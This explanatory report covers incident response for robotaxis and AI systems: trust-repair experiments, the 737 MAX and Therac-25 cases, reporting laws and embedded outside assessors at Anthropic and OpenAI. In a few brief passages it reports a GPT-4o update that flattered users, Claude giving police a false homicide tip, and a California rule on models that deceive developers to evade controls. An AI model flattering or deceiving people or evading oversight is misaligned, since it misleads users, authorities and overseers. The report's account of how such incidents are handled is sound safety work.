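Long stages can still do harm if they delay all the later ones. Self-driving cars that drove 80% of American miles and were 90% safer than human drivers would prevent about 27,000 deaths a year at the 2016 death rate. Each year of delay in reaching that point would mean about that many additional deaths.

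The same would be true of a year's delay caused by a disaster. A six-month pause would therefore be worthwhile if it removed more than a 10% chance of a five-year setback, even without counting the disaster's own victims. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life of all. This was Kalra's judgement, not a result of the model, and the RAND article gives no data for it. Kalra concluded that the cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

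A severe failure can set back the company involved without stopping the rest of its industry. The Uber and Cruise crashes interrupted or ended those companies' programmes, but Waymo kept expanding after both. Three Mile Island is a better example of one accident holding back a whole industry, though opposition to nuclear power and its high costs had other causes too.

An early disaster is therefore likely to delay the company responsible, but there is much weaker evidence that it would delay the whole industry. Robotaxis have not yet had a disaster with many victims, though a fault shared by thousands of cars could cause one. That possibility is a better reason to keep early stages small than the record of single crashes so far.

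## What the evidence implies for incident response

A severe failure can happen even in a carefully staged deployment, and the company then has to decide what to do and what to say. Most experiments on trust repair, meaning attempts to restore trust after a failure, cover only what to say.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students carried out military scouting missions in a computer simulation. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, injuring no one. In one mission, the partner blamed a sensor too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because time was short.

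The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
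| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation raised all three ratings. The choice explanation repaired only ability, and benevolence fell further. Human and robot partners did not differ significantly, but with 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from continuing the mission, though this does not affect the comparison between the two explanations.

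Many severe failures involve a choice as well as an error. Uber, for example, had made its test car wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms. If these results apply outside the laboratory, a company in that position would keep more trust by blaming its software than by admitting the trade-off, even if blaming the software is less honest.

Verbal attempts to repair trust usually restore little of it. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. They compared attempts at repair with doing nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

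In some individual experiments, trust partly recovered after a failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people regained 44% of their lost trust after the robot apologized in one construction-style task, and 38% in another. They regained more confidence in how the robot communicated than in its competence. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports that average trust in a drone fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after it gave bad advice, then rose to 3.29, recovering about a third of the loss. That average includes drones that did not apologize, so some trust returned without an apology. Trust was higher in the drones that did apologize (3.71 against 3.26), but these figures include ratings from before the failure, so the apology may not explain the whole gap.

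The findings on denials conflict. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found in *Would You Trust Me Now?* that a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, but Romeo, Torre and colleagues found in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* that denials, promises and justifications all repaired trust. The kind of failure may matter. In Quinn's *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (2018), 74 students chose taxi fares with an automated aid that failed in a fifth of trials. Apologies restored more trust when the failure looked like incompetence than when it looked like dishonesty.

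In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had only apologized. A company that does not yet know the cause of a crash should therefore not promise that such a crash will never happen again.

There is very little evidence about how long repaired trust lasts. The missions in Kox and colleagues' experiment took about 12 minutes each. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) reports an experiment where 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes, after which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored its trustworthiness. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover in between. Quinn also cites an experiment by Robinette and others in which apologies and promises affected whether people relied on a robot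 only when given just before the next decision. An apology on the day of a crash may therefore have little effect on whether a customer books a ride a month later.

After a real failure, people also judge the organization, which these experiments mostly leave out. *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?* reports an experiment on ways to repair trust after a health-care institution had let patients down. Organizational change accounted for 33% of the variation in trust scores before and after the repair, and an apology from a health-care provider for 26%. An administrator's apology accounted for only 4%, close to the 2% that came from asking people twice. By analogy, a chief executive's apology may restore less trust than a visible change in how the company works, though nobody has tested this with a robotaxi company.

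### Restoring trust and deserving it

In Kox and colleagues' simulation, students rated their partner's ability 0.6 points higher after an explanation, even though nobody had replaced its weak sensor. They then followed its next instruction. In a real minefield, the explanation would have put them in more danger.

An apology that raises trust in an unrepaired system makes people less safe if their caution was protecting them. Suppose wary drivers fail to catch 2% of a driver-assistance system's dangerous errors, and reassured drivers fail to catch 5%. If the software has not changed, the reassurance makes crashes two and a half times as common. In Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, by contrast, a fall in trust made students less likely to accept the next wrong diagnosis.

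Once the company has corrected the fault, low trust can do harm because people may avoid a system that would now help them. They need evidence they can check. The construction study recommends that robots show photographs of the work, display a confidence level and let users verify the result. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a paper about chatbot apologies, cites research in which robots that apologized and gave a plan for fixing the error seemed more capable than those that only apologized, although giving a plan does not fix the error.

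A company can apologize at once to the people it has hurt, because it owes them an apology regardless of how the apology affects trust. It should wait until the system is safe before telling everyone else that it is safe.

### The first hours

No experiment has compared ways of responding to a real severe failure. The evidence for each step is anecdotal and biased towards responses that went wrong, because those attract investigations.

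The first task is to protect the people affected. A robotaxi that may have hit someone should stay still until a person has checked around it, but Cruise's car moved before anyone had checked. With a chatbot, the people at risk may not know that the advice they received was dangerous, so the company may need to search its records and contact them.

Next, the company should preserve the data. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Tesla said it could not find key data from the Key Largo crash, and that a specialist hired by the victims' lawyers later recovered it from the car. U.S. airlines must keep wreckage and recordings intact until the NTSB takes charge of them. Similarly, a chatbot company should save the exact model, the system prompt and the conversations before restoring an older version, because the change may destroy this evidence.

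Stopping the affected function comes next, or at the same time if people are still in danger. The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest case for doing it early. After the first crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design. A second crash killed 157 people three months later.

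The decision whether to ground the MAX was harder than it looks in hindsight. Regulators often leave aircraft in service while a manufacturer corrects a fault, usually without another crash. But stopping is most valuable when every unit shares the fault, and the FAA already had reason to think that every MAX did. The disruption caused by stopping also varies greatly. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o and keep ChatGPT running, while grounding an airliner disrupts travel for months.

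The company should also tell regulators everything it knows, including the worst part, and say what it doesn't yet know. Cruise's omissions led to a criminal charge. Candour may not prevent a suspension, but it makes the company's later evidence of a fix more believable. A company has to notice a failure before it can report it, and not noticing seems to be the main reason the Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip so late.

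### From the cause to a return

Incident responders can be too quick to accept the first plausible cause. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described an example in their 1993 investigation of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. After an overdose in Ontario, the manufacturer suspected a switch but could not reproduce the fault. It still redesigned the part and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

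Therac-25 radiation therapy machines kept overdosing patients. In Texas in 1986, the manufacturer's engineers again failed to reproduce an overdose, and the hospital resumed treatment. Four days later the same machine overdosed another patient, who died. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found the fault the engineers had missed, which appeared when someone edited the settings quickly.

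If engineers can reproduce a failure, they can test whether a correction prevents it. NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's correction of a specific mistake in its code, whereas Waymo's recall did not stop its cars from entering construction zones. Waymo's correction may have worked for the road closures that exposed the fault but not for different layouts. Tests should therefore include many variations of the incident as well as an exact copy.

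The conditions for returning a system to service should be specific enough that the system could fail them. For example, a company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than 1 in 100 construction closures needs to test them on about 300 varied closures without a mistake. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 closures, also without a mistake. A realistic simulator could supply most of these closures.

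The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States 20 months after its grounding, under strict conditions. Boeing had to change the flight-control software so that it no longer relied on a single sensor, pilots needed new training, and airlines had to test-fly each stored aircraft before it carried passengers. These conditions addressed the cause of the crashes, but one successful return doesn't show that such strict conditions are always necessary.

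### Who investigates

The company whose system failed usually has the best access to the data and the strongest motive to read it favourably. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to include. Hiring outsiders only partly solves the problem, because the company still has a say in what they examine. The law firm Cruise hired, for example, did not examine the safety of its cars.

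A regulator can demand evidence, but it may have contributed to the failure. This is the main argument for having separate investigators in aviation. The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticize the agencies that write the rules. After the Delray Beach crash, it cited failures by NHTSA as well as Tesla.

Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. American law also bars lawyers from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives people more reason to be frank with investigators. The NTSB depends on companies for technical help, and those it makes "parties" to an investigation must agree to rules on what they may publish. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of the Mountain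 View crash after the company released information early.

Independent investigations are slow, and their recommendations are not binding. The NTSB took 20 months to report on Uber's crash, and it could not force Tesla to act on its advice. A regulator that can stop a service immediately is therefore still needed alongside such investigations.

Aviation also collects warnings before anyone is hurt, through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It is more credible because NASA can't punish anyone. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is, but a single report can reveal one that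 nobody knew about. Employees of robotaxi and AI companies could use a similar system to report near misses without having to trust their employer or its regulator.

### What companies must report

The table gives the main reporting duties and their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Main trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | Crashes with serious consequences, such as a death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian hit | 5 days; monthly for many lesser crashes of driverless cars | In force since 2021 |
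| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
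| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

NHTSA's order covers crashes of both driverless cars and cars with Level 2 driver assistance if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. This makes it harder for a company to leave out a crash because the system had just switched off. Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They now have five, which gives them more time to check the facts, but a fault that every car shares could hurt more people in the meantime. The order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report cars that entered construction zones without hitting anything.

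The EU requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents include deaths to which an AI system contributed indirectly, so a suicide after conversations with a chatbot could qualify, but only if the company accepts, or an authority establishes, that the chatbot contributed.

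California's law is narrower. Among other things, it covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so one suicide would not normally count. From July 2027, a separate California law will require companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count is little evidence of what else the chatbots told those users.

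The laws on frontier AI mostly leave out near misses, with one exception in California. Developers there must report when a model deceives them to evade their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia would probably not have met this standard, because Claude deceived the police rather than its developer, and the tip posed no catastrophic risk.

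California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will learn little from them. The state will instead publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage fuller reports, as it does in aviation, but aviation investigators also publish detailed findings about individual accidents.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies began admitting outside assessors to their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

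Such assessors could help with incidents because they already know the systems and have access to evidence that a company might not volunteer. They can also see models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and was seeking this kind of role, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Still, a test of the final model cannot prevent an accident that happens during training.

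How much the public learns from an outside review depends on the publication terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance faster.

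METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can therefore tell that important evidence is missing, though they cannot check METR's interpretation of it. METR could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

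OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

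NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access OpenAI gave outside assessors appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access promised by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agrees that it falls short of the pledge but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it could say if OpenAI withheld something important.

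These outside assessors study how models behave and how well companies test them, which is different from investigating a death. A company that admits them voluntarily also decides which questions they may pursue. The NTSB can open an investigation and demand records without a company's consent, and no AI company has yet given an outside assessor that power.
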